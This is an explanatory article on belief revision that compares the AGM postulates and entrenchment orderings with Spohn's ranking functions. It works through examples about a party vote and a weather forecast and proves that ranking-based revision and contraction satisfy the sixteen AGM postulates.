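# Belief revision by ranking functions and by the AGM postulates: how strength of belief decides which beliefs are given up

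## How the two theories represent beliefs and their strength

Philosophers, logicians and computer scientists study belief revision, or how a person should change their beliefs on learning something new, especially when it contradicts what they already believe. The best-known theory, AGM, is named after the initials of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It orders beliefs from those the person would give up easily to those they would hold on to longest. The German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn developed the other theory, ranking theory, in 1983 and set it out in English in 1988. It replaces the ordering with numbers that measure how strongly the person disbelieves something.

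An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) shows the difficulty that both theories address. Abe and Bob believe that the Liberal Party will support a proposal to subsidize the steel industry, and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. They therefore also believe that she will vote for it if and only if her party supports it. Then both men learn that the party will not support the proposal. Giving up the belief that it will is not enough to restore consistency, because their other two beliefs together still imply that the party will support it. Each man must also give up his belief about her vote, his belief that her vote goes with the party's, or both, and logic doesn't determine which. Abe still expects her to vote for the proposal, as a rebel, while Bob concludes that she won't.

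### Worlds, propositions and the core

The theories are easiest to compare in terms of possible worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* defines a possible world as a complete specification of only those features of reality that matter in the context. Two things matter to Abe and Bob, so four worlds are enough.

| World | Does the party support the subsidy? | Does Ms Smith vote for it? |
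|---|---|---|
| w1 | yes | yes |
| w2 | yes | no |
| w3 | no | yes |
| w4 | no | no |

A proposition is the set of worlds in which a given sentence is true. "The party supports the subsidy" is P = {w1, w2}, "Ms Smith votes for the subsidy" is V = {w1, w3}, and "Ms Smith votes for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it" is L = {w1, w4}. The negation of a proposition is the set of all other worlds, the conjunction of two propositions is the set of worlds they share, and one proposition entails another when every world in the first is also in the second. The four worlds give sixteen propositions, including the contradiction, which contains no worlds, and the tautology, which contains all four.

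A person's belief set consists of all the propositions they believe. Both theories require it to be consistent and to contain everything that follows from its members. A single proposition, called the core, then determines the whole belief set. The core is the set of worlds the person does not disbelieve at all, and the person believes exactly those propositions that contain the whole core. Before the news, Abe and Bob both have the core {w1}, so they believe the eight propositions that contain w1, including P, V and L. A larger core means fewer beliefs. Somebody with the core {w1, w4} believes four propositions, the strongest of which is L, and somebody whose core contains all four worlds believes only the tautology.

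AGM's founders wrote their theory for sentences of a formal language rather than for sets of worlds. This choice matters little. Spohn points out in *AGM, Ranking Theory, and the Many Ways to Cope with Examples* that the two formats can be translated into each other, and that logically equivalent sentences, which AGM treats alike anyway, become one proposition.

Both theories idealize a good deal by assuming that people believe all the logical consequences of their beliefs. Nobody does, since nobody could work them all out. Isaac Levi, an American philosopher whose studies of the 1970s raised many of the field's main questions, answered that a belief set contains what a person is committed to believing, whether or not they live up to the commitment. Spohn argued in *Ordinal Conditional Functions* (1988) that the idealization enters earlier, with the decision to treat beliefs as propositions.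 Someone who believes a sentence but not an equivalent one has not fully grasped what the sentences mean, and so already falls outside the model. Huber states plainly in *Ranking Theory* that the theory is about ideal agents, who never forget, believe every logical truth and have no computational limits. Both theories are therefore accounts of how such a reasoner ought to change their mind, not descriptions of what people do.

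### AGM: three operations and sixteen postulates

AGM grew out of several separate lines of work. Gärdenfors, a Swedish philosopher, published papers between 1978 and 1981 on how changes of belief relate to conditional sentences, asking what it takes to accept "if A, then B". Alchourrón and Makinson had studied changes in legal codes. Meanwhile, computer scientists were looking for orderly ways to update a database when a new entry conflicts with old ones. According to its abstract on PhilArchive, the 1985 paper by Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson extended Gärdenfors's general postulates for changing a theory and the other two writers' study of the largest parts of a theory that survive the removal of a proposition.

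AGM has three ways to change a belief set. One of them, expansion, adds a proposition and removes nothing. Suppose Clara believes only L, so that her core is {w1, w4}, and she learns that the party will not support the subsidy. Her new core is the part of her old core where this is true, {w4}, so she keeps all her beliefs and gains some.

Bob cannot proceed like this, because his core {w1} has no world in common with {w3, w4}. He needs a revision, which adds the new proposition and removes as much as consistency requires. His new core must be a non-empty subset of {w3, w4}, which leaves three candidates. With {w3} he keeps V and loses L, with {w4} he keeps L and loses V, and with {w3, w4} he loses both.

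Contraction means giving up a belief without adopting its negation. AGM's founders did most of their work on this operation. Suppose Bob only has to stop believing P. Their method first collects the largest parts of his belief set that do not imply P. There are two, and each adds one world without party support back into the core. The first gives {w1, w3}, where he keeps V, and the second gives {w1, w4}, where he keeps L. A selection function then picks the best of these parts, and Bob keeps whatever all the chosen parts have in common. This method, called partial meet contraction, was the main innovation of the 1985 paper.

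The two extreme ways to select are both bad. If the function always picks exactly one part, a later revision by the negation of the abandoned belief leaves a single world in the core, so the person has an opinion on every question. If it always picks all the parts, the same revision leaves the person believing only that negation and its consequences. A sensible selection lies somewhere between these extremes, and the AGM postulates are conditions it must meet. The table gives the sixteen standard postulates, eight for revising a belief set by a proposition A and eight for contracting it by A.

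| Change | Postulate | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Revision | Closure | The new belief set contains everything that follows from it. |
| Revision | Success | The person believes A afterwards. |
| Revision | Inclusion | The person adopts no belief that does not follow from the old beliefs together with A. |
| Revision | Preservation | If the person did not believe not-A, they keep all their old beliefs. |
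| Revision | Congruence | Logically equivalent pieces of news have the same result. |
| Revision | Consistency | If A is consistent, so are the new beliefs. |
| Revision | Superexpansion | What the person believes after revising by "A and B" also follows if they revise by A and then simply add B. |
| Revision | Subexpansion | If revising by A does not make the person believe not-B, then whatever follows from revising by A and adding B is also believed after revising by "A and B". |
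| Contraction | Closure | The new belief set contains everything that follows from it. |
| Contraction | Success | The person no longer believes A, unless A is a logical truth. |
| Contraction | Inclusion | The person gains no beliefs. |
| Contraction | Vacuity | If the person did not believe A in the first place, nothing changes. |
| Contraction | Congruence | Giving up either of two equivalent propositions has the same result. |
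| Contraction | Recovery | If the person adds A again, every lost belief comes back. |
| Contraction | Intersection (or Conjunctive overlap) | A belief that survives giving up A, and also survives giving up B, survives giving up "A and B". |
| Contraction | Conjunctive inclusion | If giving up "A and B" costs the person A, then whatever survives it also survives giving up A alone. |

Most of these postulates express one idea, that a person should lose and gain no more beliefs than the change requires. Recovery is the most disputed of the sixteen. It holds for Bob. If he gives up P by moving to the core {w1, w4} and then comes to believe P again, he returns to the core {w1} and regains his belief about Ms Smith's vote.

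Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that a contraction satisfies the six postulates from Closure to Recovery exactly when some selection function produces it. It also satisfies Intersection and Conjunctive inclusion exactly when the selection follows a transitive preference, so a person who prefers one part to a second and the second to a third does not prefer the third to the first.

Spohn's *Ranking Functions, AGM Style* restates the eight revision postulates in terms of cores and reduces them to two conditions. First, the core after revising by A must be a non-empty part of A. Second, if that core overlaps B, then the core after revising by "A and B" must be the overlap. Closure and Congruence need no statement, because they come with the use of propositions. Success and Consistency make up the first condition, and the other postulates follow from the second. For example, suppose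 Bob would respond to the news "P and V are not both true" by concluding that both are false. His new core would be {w4}, where the party does not support the subsidy. If he instead heard the more specific news that the party does not support it, his core would again have to be {w4}. He may not expect Ms Smith to vote against the subsidy on hearing the first report but for it on hearing the more specific one, because the latter only adds something he had already concluded from the former.

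Two equations connect revision with contraction. In them, K is the belief set, K∗A is its revision by A, K÷A is its contraction by A and K+A is its expansion by A.

Levi identity: K∗A = (K÷not-A) + A

Harper identity: K÷A = (K∗not-A) ∩ K

Levi's equation defines revision in terms of contraction. To accept A, you first give up not-A and then add A, which can no longer cause a contradiction. The Canadian philosopher William Harper's equation defines contraction in terms of revision. To give up A, you keep only those present beliefs that you would still hold if you accepted not-A. The new core is then the union of the old core and the core you would have after accepting not-A. If Bob would move from {w1} to {w4} on learning that P is false, then giving up P without replacement takes him to {w1, w4}. Expanding by not-P from there takes him to {w4}, as Levi's equation requires. Because each operation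 can be defined from the other, it hardly matters which one a theory takes as basic.

### Entrenchment, and its picture as spheres

The postulates narrow Bob's options to {w3}, {w4} or {w3, w4}. In AGM, the choice among these depends on his entrenchment ordering, which ranks his beliefs by how reluctant he is to give them up. Gärdenfors's original idea was that entrenchment reflects how useful a belief is for explanation and inquiry, so people should normally give up a single observation before a law of nature.

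An entrenchment ordering has to meet five conditions. It is transitive. If A entails B, then B is at least as entrenched as A, since a person who gives up B cannot keep A (Dominance). A conjunction is at least as entrenched as at least one of its two parts, since a person who gives up the conjunction must give up one of them (Conjunctivity). Propositions the person does not believe are at the bottom (Minimality), and only logical truths are at the top (Maximality).

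Within these limits, a person who comes to accept A keeps every belief that is more entrenched than not-A, adds A, and draws all the consequences. The news that the party will not support the subsidy contradicts P, so Bob keeps only the beliefs he holds more firmly than P. For Bob, L is more entrenched than P and V is exactly as entrenched as P, so he keeps L and gives up V. From L and the news he infers that Ms Smith will not vote for the proposal. Abe's ordering has V and L the other way round, so he keeps V and gives up L.

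The tie is unavoidable because any two of the propositions P, V and L entail the third. By Dominance and Conjunctivity, a person therefore cannot hold one of them less firmly than both of the others.

In 1988 Adam Grove represented the ordering as a system of nested spheres, an idea he adapted from David Lewis's theory of counterfactual conditionals. The core is the smallest sphere, each larger sphere contains the smaller ones, and the outermost contains every world. The farther out a world lies, the less plausible the person finds it. When the person revises by A, the new core consists of the A-worlds in the smallest sphere that contains any. Bob's spheres are {w1}, {w1, w4}, {w1, w2, w4}, and the set of all four worlds. The smallest one containing a world without party support is {w1, w4}, so his new core is {w4}. Abe's second sphere is {w1, w3}, so his new core is {w3}.

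In a system of spheres, a belief is more entrenched the farther out one must go to find a world where it is false. Grove proved that every system of spheres yields a revision that satisfies the eight postulates, and that every revision satisfying them comes from some system of spheres. Gärdenfors and Makinson proved the same of entrenchment orderings, so the postulates, orderings and spheres all describe one theory. The sphere model assumes that for every consistent proposition, some smallest sphere contains a world where it is true. This assumption is easy to miss in small examples but is not obvious when there are infinitely many worlds, and Lewis rejected it in his own theory. Ranking theory makes the same assumption.

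The spheres are ordered but have no widths. In the picture, w4 lies nearer to Bob's core than w2 does, but there is no fact about how much nearer.

### Ranking functions

Spohn came to the subject while writing a study of causation, which Spohn (2002) recalls led him from Lewis's counterfactuals through Gärdenfors's account of them and into the theory of induction. He thought Gärdenfors's description of how beliefs change was incomplete. It used a belief set and a relation of epistemic importance, and it could describe successive changes only if that relation stayed fixed. Spohn saw no reason why it should, since a person's sense of which beliefs matter most is part of their state of mind and can change too. He found a way to complete the description in April 1982 and included it in his 1983 *Habilitationsschrift* (the thesis that qualifies a German academic for a professorship) under the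 name "ordinal conditional functions", which was later replaced by "ranking functions".

A negative ranking function κ assigns to each proposition a natural number or infinity, according to three axioms:

κ(W) = 0, where W is the set of all worlds

κ(∅) = ∞, where ∅ is the contradiction

κ(A or B) = min{κ(A), κ(B)}

The negative rank of A, written κ(A), is the degree to which the person disbelieves A. Rank 0 means that they do not disbelieve it. By the key axiom, which concerns disjunctions, a person disbelieves "A or B" exactly as strongly as whichever of the two they disbelieve less. It follows that, when there are finitely many worlds, the rank of a proposition is the lowest rank of any world in it, so the ranks of the four worlds determine the ranks of all sixteen propositions about Ms Smith and her party. Spohn compares this with probability, where a proposition's probability is the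 sum of those of its worlds.

Since every world lies either in A or in not-A, at least one of κ(A) and κ(not-A) must be 0, so the person cannot disbelieve both. If they disbelieve neither, they suspend judgment. To believe A is to disbelieve not-A, so the positive rank β(A) = κ(not-A) is the degree to which the person believes A. The two-sided rank τ(A) = β(A) − κ(A) is positive when the person believes A, negative when they disbelieve it, and 0 when they suspend judgment.

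By the third axiom, someone who believes A and believes B also believes "A and B". Both κ(not-A) and κ(not-B) are above 0, and the rank of "not-A or not-B" is the smaller of the two, so it is above 0 as well. High probability does not carry over to conjunctions in this way. Each ticket in a large lottery will very probably lose, but it is certain that they won't all lose.

The following ranks fit what Bob and Abe believe.

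| World | Bob | Abe |
|---|---|---|
| w1 (party supports, Smith votes for) | 0 | 0 |
| w2 (party supports, Smith does not) | 4 | 4 |
| w3 (party does not support, Smith votes for) | 5 | 2 |
| w4 (party does not support, Smith does not) | 2 | 5 |

The core is the set of worlds with rank 0, which is {w1} for both men. Bob's degree of belief in V is 2, the lowest rank among the worlds where V is false, w2 and w4. His degree of belief in L is 4, the lower of the ranks of w2 and w3, and his degree of belief in P is 2. Abe's degrees of belief are 4 in V, 2 in L and 2 in P. Ordering beliefs by their positive rank recovers each man's entrenchment ordering, including the tie between his two weakest beliefs, and ordering worlds by their negative rank recovers his spheres.

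The numbers contain one thing that the spheres lack, the distances between worlds, and Spohn uses the distances to define conditional ranks:

κ(B|A) = κ(A and B) − κ(A)

The conditional rank κ(B|A) is the degree to which a person disbelieves B on the supposition that A. It is defined as κ(A and B) − κ(A), so κ(A and B) = κ(A) + κ(B|A). The sum makes intuitive sense because "A and B" can be false in two ways. A may be false, which contributes κ(A), or A may be true and B false, which contributes κ(B|A). For example, Bob disbelieves to degree 5, the rank of w3, that the party withholds its support and Ms Smith still votes for the subsidy. He disbelieves to degree 2 that the party withholds its support. On the supposition that it does, he therefore disbelieves to degree 5 − 2 = 3 that she votes for the subsidy.

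The economist G. L. S. Shackle reached nearly the same axioms decades earlier with his degrees of "potential surprise", but for conjunctions he took the larger of the two numbers instead of their sum. Under his rule, Bob would find w3 only as surprising as the more surprising of the two steps that lead to it, so its degree would be 3. The rule needs a conditional degree of surprise, which Shackle never defined. Spohn defines one by subtracting ranks, which presupposes that differences between ranks are meaningful. Critics have found this assumption mysterious. Spohn replies that the way a person gives up several beliefs in turn fixes the ranks up to the choice of a unit.

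A person believes B conditionally on A when κ(not-B|A) is above 0. This differs from believing that either A is false or B is true, which is how logicians read "if A, then B" in its weakest sense. In that sense Bob believes to degree 2 that if the party does not support the subsidy, Ms Smith votes for it, because the only world that makes this false is w4. But he believes it only because he believes that the party will support the subsidy. On the supposition that it won't, he believes that she won't vote for it either. *Ranking Theory*, by Kern-Isberner, Skovgaard-Olsen and Spohn, gives a similar example about a creature called Tweetie. Someone who assumes that Tweetie is not a penguin believes, in the weak sense, that if it is a penguin it can fly. Conditionally on its being a penguin, they believe that it cannot.

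### The rule for changing ranks

Conditional ranks make possible a rule for learning. Suppose an experience bears directly on A and on nothing else. It may make A-worlds as a group more plausible than they were, compared with the rest, but it gives the person no reason to change their view of how one A-world compares with another, or of how the worlds outside A compare among themselves. So the A-worlds move as one block, and the not-A-worlds as another. What remains to be settled is how far apart the blocks should end up, and that depends on how firmly the person comes to believe A. Spohn made this a separate number, n. His rule, which has the name result-oriented conditionalization and the symbol A→n, takes a ranking function κ to a new one, κ′:

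κ′(w) = κ(w) − κ(A), if w is an A-world

κ′(w) = κ(w) − κ(not-A) + n, if w is not an A-world

Subtracting κ(A) from the rank of every A-world, and κ(not-A) from the rank of every not-A-world, brings the lowest rank in each group down to 0. Adding n to the ranks of the not-A-worlds then makes the person believe A to degree exactly n. The new rank of any proposition B is the smaller of κ(B|A) and κ(B|not-A) + n. The rule corresponds closely to one that Richard Jeffrey gave for probabilities in 1965, to cover cases where a person becomes more confident of something without becoming certain.

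Suppose Bob now learns that the party will not support the subsidy and comes to believe this to degree 3. This proposition, not-P, is the set {w3, w4}. Before he learns it, not-P has rank 2 and P has rank 0.

| World | Bob's old rank | Calculation | Bob's new rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | 0 | 0 − 0 + 3 | 3 |
| w2 | 4 | 4 − 0 + 3 | 7 |
| w3 | 5 | 5 − 2 | 3 |
| w4 | 2 | 2 − 2 | 0 |

Bob's new core is {w4}, so he believes that the party will not support the subsidy and that Ms Smith will not vote for it. The two-sided rank of V has gone from 2 to −3, since the best worlds in which she votes for it, w1 and w3, now have rank 3. He still believes L, but its degree has dropped from 4 to 3. Earlier, the least implausible way for L to be false was that Ms Smith would defy a party that supported the subsidy, at rank 4. Now it is that she will defy a party that opposes it, at rank 3. An entrenchment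 ordering shows that Bob keeps L, and the ranks also show how much less firmly he believes it.

Within each block, the distance from w1 to w2 is still 4 and the distance from w4 to w3 is still 3. For Abe, the same calculation gives w3 rank 0 and w4 rank 3, and he still believes that Ms Smith will vote for the proposal.

The rule also covers changes other than learning that A. If the person already believes A, an n above the present degree strengthens the belief and a lower positive n weakens it, but they still believe A. Setting n to 0 gives A and not-A the same rank, so the person believes neither. If they believed A before, this is contraction. If Bob performs P→0, his worlds get the ranks 0, 4, 3 and 0, and his core becomes {w1, w4}, the same core that the Harper identity gave.

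Revision by A corresponds to A→n for any n above 0. The new core is the same for every such n, because it consists of the lowest-ranked A-worlds and all not-A worlds end up above 0. Spohn showed that contraction and revision defined this way satisfy all sixteen AGM postulates, so the two theories agree on a single change of belief. But n does affect the ranks of the rejected worlds. If Bob had heard the news about his party as a rumour and believed it only to degree 1, w1 would have rank 1 instead of 3.

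## A weather forecast contradicts a belief: one revision, and the same result in both theories

The philosopher Franz Huber's standard example is a little harder than Bob's, which involved only two questions and news that directly contradicted one of his beliefs. Sophia believes that it will be sunny on Wednesday (A), that it will rain on Tuesday (B) and that weather forecasts are always right (C). On Monday she learns that the forecast predicts rain for both days (D). None of her three beliefs conflicts with D by itself, but C and D together imply that Wednesday won't be sunny, so she can't keep both A and C. She can keep B whatever she does about the other two.

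### Sophia's revision by entrenchment

Huber first works through the case with an entrenchment ordering, in *Belief Revision I* (2014). Suppose that Sophia holds A least firmly of the three, then B, and C most firmly. She also believes not-D, because A and C together entail it: if Wednesday will be sunny and forecasts are always right, then no forecast predicts rain for that day. By Dominance and Conjunctivity, not-D must be at least as entrenched as the weaker of A and C, which is A. Huber allows it to be more entrenched than A, but for simplicity let the two be equal. From the weakest up, the ordering is then:

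A and not-D (equal), then B, then C

B and C are more entrenched than not-D, so by AGM's rule Sophia keeps them, adds D and must give up A. She infers from C and D that it will rain on Wednesday. Her new beliefs include B, C, D and not-A.

This result depends on how Sophia ordered her beliefs as well as on the news. If she had trusted forecasts less than her expectation of a sunny Wednesday, the same rule would have let her keep A and conclude that forecasts are sometimes wrong. Both theories determine what follows once she has an ordering, but they don't settle whether she ought to trust forecasts more than her expectation.

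### The same revision by ranks

Four yes-or-no questions give sixteen combinations of answers, but three of them are impossible, which leaves thirteen possible worlds. If forecasts are always right and the forecast predicts rain for both days, it will rain on Tuesday and it won't be sunny on Wednesday. The following ranks fit Sophia's ordering.

| World | Sunny on Wednesday (A) | Rain on Tuesday (B) | Forecasts always right (C) | Rain forecast for both days (D) | Rank |
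|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | yes | yes | yes | no | 0 |
| s2 | no | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| s3 | yes | no | yes | no | 2 |
| s4 | yes | yes | no | no | 3 |
| s5 | yes | no | no | yes | 5 |
| the other eight | | | | | 6 or more |

Her core is {s1}, where A, B and C are true and D is false. The degree to which she believes something is the rank of the lowest-ranked world where it is false. For both A and not-D that world is s2, at rank 1, so she believes each to degree 1. For B it is s3, at rank 2, and for C it is s4, at rank 3, so she believes B to degree 2 and C to degree 3. These degrees put her beliefs in the same order as before.

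When she revises by D, her new core consists of the lowest-ranked worlds where D is true. D is true in s2, s5 and some of the eight worlds the table leaves out, and s2 has the lowest rank of these. Her new core is therefore {s2}. She now believes that the forecast predicts rain, that it is right, that it will rain on Tuesday and that Wednesday won't be sunny. This is the same result as before.

In one world, the forecast predicts rain for both days, but only Tuesday is rainy and Wednesday is sunny, so forecasts are not always right. If this world also had rank 1, it would tie with s2, and Sophia's new core would contain both. She would still believe B, but she would give up A and C, and believe only that exactly one of them is true.

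### Which beliefs can go

Huber describes the general principle in steps. The least entrenched beliefs have to go first, and if that isn't enough to restore consistency, the next least entrenched have to go too, and so on. This is a useful first approximation, but it suggests that Sophia must clear out all her weaker beliefs before she may touch a firmer one. She need not. The exact condition is that she believes X after revising by D just when

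κ(D and not-X) > κ(D)

Her new core contains exactly the D-worlds of rank κ(D), which is the lowest rank of any D-world. She believes X afterwards if X is true in every world in this core, which means that every world where D is true and X is false has a rank higher than κ(D).

The computer scientists Moisés Goldszmidt and Judea Pearl use an equivalent test in *Reasoning With Qualitative Probabilities Can Be Tractable* (1992). They conclude X when κ(D and X) is lower than κ(D and not-X). The difference between the two ranks is the degree to which a person believes X, supposing D.

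| X | Degree of belief before the news | κ(D and X) | κ(D and not-X) | After the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 1 | Sophia believes not-A |
| B | 2 | 1 | 5 | she keeps B |
| C | 3 | 1 | 5 | she keeps C |

Supposing D, Sophia thus believes B, C and not-A, each to degree 4. The condition also determines which new beliefs she forms. She did not believe not-A on Monday morning, but not-A meets the condition because the lowest-ranked world where D and A are both true is s5, at rank 5.

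One half of the principle that the weakest beliefs go is strictly true. A person never loses a belief that is firmer than the one the news overturns. In Sophia's case the news overturns not-D. Suppose she believes X more firmly than not-D, which means that κ(not-X) > κ(D). Every world where D is true and X is false is, of course, a world where X is false. The lowest rank among the worlds of the narrower kind can't be below the lowest rank among those of the wider kind. Therefore:

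κ(D and not-X) ≥ κ(not-X) > κ(D)

So X meets the condition and survives. It follows that Sophia can only lose beliefs that she holds no more firmly than not-D.

The other half is false, because a belief can be much weaker than the overturned one and still survive. Suppose Sophia also believes, to degree 1, that the bakery will open on Friday (F), and sees no connection between the bakery and the weather forecast. Spohn's 1988 paper, *Ordinal Conditional Functions*, defines two propositions as independent when the rank of each combination of them, negated or not, is the sum of the separate ranks. Her degree of belief in C is 3, so the ranks are as follows.

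| | Bakery opens (F) | Bakery does not open (not-F) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts always right (C) | 0 | 1 |
| Forecasts sometimes wrong (not-C) | 3 | 4 |

Suppose that, instead of learning D, she learns that a forecast was wrong last week. This overturns C, which she believed to degree 3. Since κ(not-C and not-F) is 4 and κ(not-C) is 3, she still believes that the bakery will open, to degree 1 as before. The condition therefore gives the result we would expect, because a wrong forecast is no reason for her to change her mind about the bakery.

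Sophia's degrees of belief in F and C don't by themselves guarantee that she keeps F, though. If the 4 in the table were a 3, she would still believe F to degree 1 and C to degree 3, but she would find a wrong forecast with the bakery closed just as implausible as a wrong forecast with the bakery open. If she then learned that a forecast was wrong, both worlds would enter her core, and she would no longer have a belief about whether the bakery is open. Two people can therefore believe the same two things to the same degrees and still respond differently to the same news, because their compound beliefs differ in strength.

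A weak belief can survive even when it is related to the news. In the table of five worlds, the lowest-ranked world where C is false is s4, where A and B are true and D is false. If Sophia learned on Monday morning that C is false, meaning that forecasts are sometimes wrong, she would therefore keep her beliefs in A, B and not-D, although she holds all three less firmly than C.

### The same condition in AGM's formula

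At first sight, AGM's formula seems to give a different answer about the bakery. Huber writes the formula for revising by D as

K∗D = all consequences of {X : X is more entrenched than not-D} together with D

The news that forecasts are sometimes wrong overturns C, so Sophia may keep only beliefs that are more entrenched than C. Her belief that the bakery will open on Friday is less entrenched than C, so the formula removes it. But she also believes that if forecasts are sometimes wrong, the bakery will open. Here "if" means only that either forecasts are always right or the bakery will open. She has two separate grounds for this, and it can be false only if both fail, so she believes it to degree 3 + 1 = 4. That is more than her degree of belief in C, so the formula keeps it. Together with the news, it implies that the bakery will open, so she regains that belief.

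In general, a person believes X after revising by D if and only if the conditional "if D then X", in the weak sense, is more entrenched than not-D. If the conditional is more entrenched, they keep it, and with D it yields X. Conversely, suppose X follows from D together with some of the beliefs they kept. Then those beliefs alone entail "if D then X". Each of them is more entrenched than not-D, so by Conjunctivity their conjunction is too, and by Dominance so is the conditional, which the conjunction entails.

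The conditional is false exactly when D is true and X is false, so the degree of belief in it is κ(D and not-X). The degree of belief in not-D is κ(D). The requirement that the conditional be more entrenched than not-D is therefore equivalent to κ(D and not-X) > κ(D).

Spohn states a law that explains this in his chapter of Hansson's *David Makinson on Classical Methods for Non-Classical Problems* (2013):

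β(if D then X) = β(X|D) + β(not-D)

The degree of belief in the conditional "if D, then X" is the sum of β(X|D), how strongly a person expects X if D is true, and β(not-D), how strongly they believe that D is false. For Sophia, the conditional "if the forecast predicts rain for both days, it will be sunny on Wednesday" has degree 0 + 1 = 1. She believes it only because she doesn't expect such a forecast, so she has no reason to believe it once the forecast arrives. The corresponding conditional about rain on Tuesday has degree 4 + 1 = 5, so she keeps it.

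All of this assumes that ordering beliefs by their degree gives a proper entrenchment ordering, which must meet five conditions. Transitivity holds because degrees are ordered as numbers. Dominance holds because if A entails B, then A is false in every world where B is false, so B can't have a lower degree than A. Conjunctivity holds because the degree of a conjunction is the lower of the degrees of its two parts. Minimality holds because propositions that the person doesn't believe have degree 0, the lowest. Maximality, which reserves the top place for logical truths, holds only if no other proposition has an infinite degree of belief.

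### Why ranking revision satisfies the eight revision postulates

The proof has one condition, that only the contradiction has infinite rank. Spohn calls ranking functions that meet it regular. Suppose Sophia disbelieved to an infinite degree that forecasts are ever wrong, and then learned that one was. To apply the rule for changing ranks, she would have to subtract infinity from infinity, which has no definite value. Spohn stipulates that she then ends up with inconsistent beliefs, but AGM's Consistency postulate forbids that, since what she learned was possible. With a regular function, this happens only if the news is itself a contradiction, and then the Success postulate requires her to believe a contradiction anyway.

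Regularity means that Sophia is absolutely certain only of logical truths and truths built into the set of worlds. Huber points out in *Belief Revision II* (2013) that a regular ranking function always exists, however many propositions there are, whereas a regular probability measure does not always exist. The three impossible combinations in Sophia's case do not violate regularity, because they contain no worlds and so each is the contradiction.

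Let E be the core before the change and E∗A the core after revision by A. As in the previous examples, E∗A is the set of lowest-ranked A-worlds. All eight AGM postulates follow from this.

Closure and Congruence both hold because the theory works with propositions. Whatever follows from propositions that contain the core also contains it, which gives Closure. Congruence holds because equivalent sentences express the same proposition.

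**Success and Consistency.** Every world in E∗A is an A-world, so the person believes A. If A is possible, it contains worlds, and in a regular function these have finite ranks. At least one of them has the lowest rank, so the core is not empty and the beliefs are consistent.

**Inclusion and Preservation.** Suppose first that the person didn't believe not-A. Then A is true in some world in E, and that world has rank 0. The lowest-ranked A-worlds are therefore the A-worlds in E, and these form the new core. Simply adding A to the old beliefs gives the same core, so the person gains no beliefs beyond the consequences of that addition and loses none of the old ones. If the person did believe not-A, Preservation doesn't apply, and Inclusion holds trivially because the old beliefs contradict A and everything follows from a contradiction.

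**Superexpansion and Subexpansion** compare revising by "A and B" with revising by A and then simply adding B. If B is true in at least one world of E∗A, that world is one of the lowest-ranked A-worlds, so no world where both A and B are true can have a lower rank. The lowest-ranked worlds where both are true are therefore exactly the B-worlds in E∗A, and the two procedures give the same core. If B is false throughout E∗A, adding B produces a contradiction, from which everything follows, so Superexpansion holds and Subexpansion does not apply.

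The reasoning in the last case uses only the order of the ranks, not their numerical values. It relies on the facts that some worlds in a given set have the lowest rank, and that no subset of that set can contain a world with a lower rank.

### Why ranking contraction satisfies the eight contraction postulates

Contraction is the change A→0, which brings the lowest-ranked not-A-worlds down to rank 0. The new core, written E÷A, therefore consists of the old core and these worlds:

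E÷A = E ∪ (E∗not-A)

This is the Harper identity in terms of cores. If the person didn't already believe A, the lowest-ranked not-A-worlds are already in E, so the core correctly stays the same. If A is a logical truth, the core also stays the same, because there are no not-A-worlds to add.

Suppose Sophia hears a vague rumour about the forecast and merely stops believing not-D. Her core becomes {s1, s2}. She keeps B and C, which are true in both worlds, and has no opinion about D or about Wednesday's weather. If she then accepts D, only s2 remains. This is the same core she reached by revising directly, so the Levi identity also holds.

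Closure and Congruence hold for the same reasons as before. Checking the next four postulates only requires working out how the equation changes the core.

- Success: if A is not a logical truth, the new core contains at least one world where A is false, so the person no longer believes A.
- Inclusion: the core only grows, so the person gains no beliefs.
- Vacuity: if the person didn't believe A, the core stays the same.
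- Recovery: all the worlds that enter the core are not-A-worlds. If the person accepts A again, these worlds drop out, and the old beliefs return.

Intersection and Conjunctive inclusion are about giving up a conjunction. To give up "A and B", the person adds to the core the lowest-ranked worlds where at least one of the two is false. Suppose A is false in one of these worlds. No world where A is false can have a lower rank, because "A and B" would be false there too. So this world is one of the lowest-ranked worlds where A is false, and it would also be in the core if the person had given up only A. The same reasoning applies to B. Every world in the core after giving up "A and B" is therefore in the core after giving up A or in the core after giving up B. A belief that is true throughout both of these cores is then also true throughout the core after giving up "A and B", as Intersection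 requires.

For Conjunctive inclusion, suppose that the person doesn't believe A after giving up "A and B". If they didn't believe A to begin with, giving up A changes nothing and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, one of the worlds that entered the core is a not-A-world, so the lowest-ranked not-A-worlds have the same rank as the lowest-ranked worlds where the conjunction is false. These not-A-worlds have all entered the core already, so giving up A alone adds no world that giving up the conjunction didn't add.

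Spohn gives a shorter argument in his chapter in Hansson's volume. The Harper identity turns any revision that satisfies the eight revision postulates into a contraction that satisfies the eight contraction postulates. Ranking revision satisfies the revision postulates, and the Harper identity turns it into ranking contraction, so the last two contraction postulates don't need to be checked separately.

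Contraction by a conjunction also shows which of two beliefs is weaker. Suppose Sophia has to stop believing "A and C". The lowest-ranked world where this conjunction is false is s2, at rank 1, so her core becomes {s1, s2}. She loses A and keeps C. Spohn notes in *Ranking Functions, AGM Style* that, in general, a person who gives up "A and B" loses B just when B is at most as entrenched as A. An observer who knew what Sophia would keep in each such case could work out the whole order of her beliefs without asking her how firmly she held them.

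### From AGM back to ranks

The argument so far shows that every ranking function gives an AGM revision. The converse is also true when there are finitely many worlds. For any way of revising a given belief set that satisfies the eight postulates, some regular ranking function has the same core and produces the same new beliefs for every possible piece of news.

The proof builds the ranking function by sorting worlds into layers, and a world's rank is the number of its layer. Layer 0 is the person's present core. Layer 1 is the core they would have if they learned that the actual world is not in layer 0. Layer 2 is the core they would have if they learned that it is in neither of these layers, and so on. Each layer contains at least one world, because the Success and Consistency postulates require the new core to be non-empty and to lie inside whatever the person learns. With finitely many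 worlds, the process therefore ends with every world in some layer.

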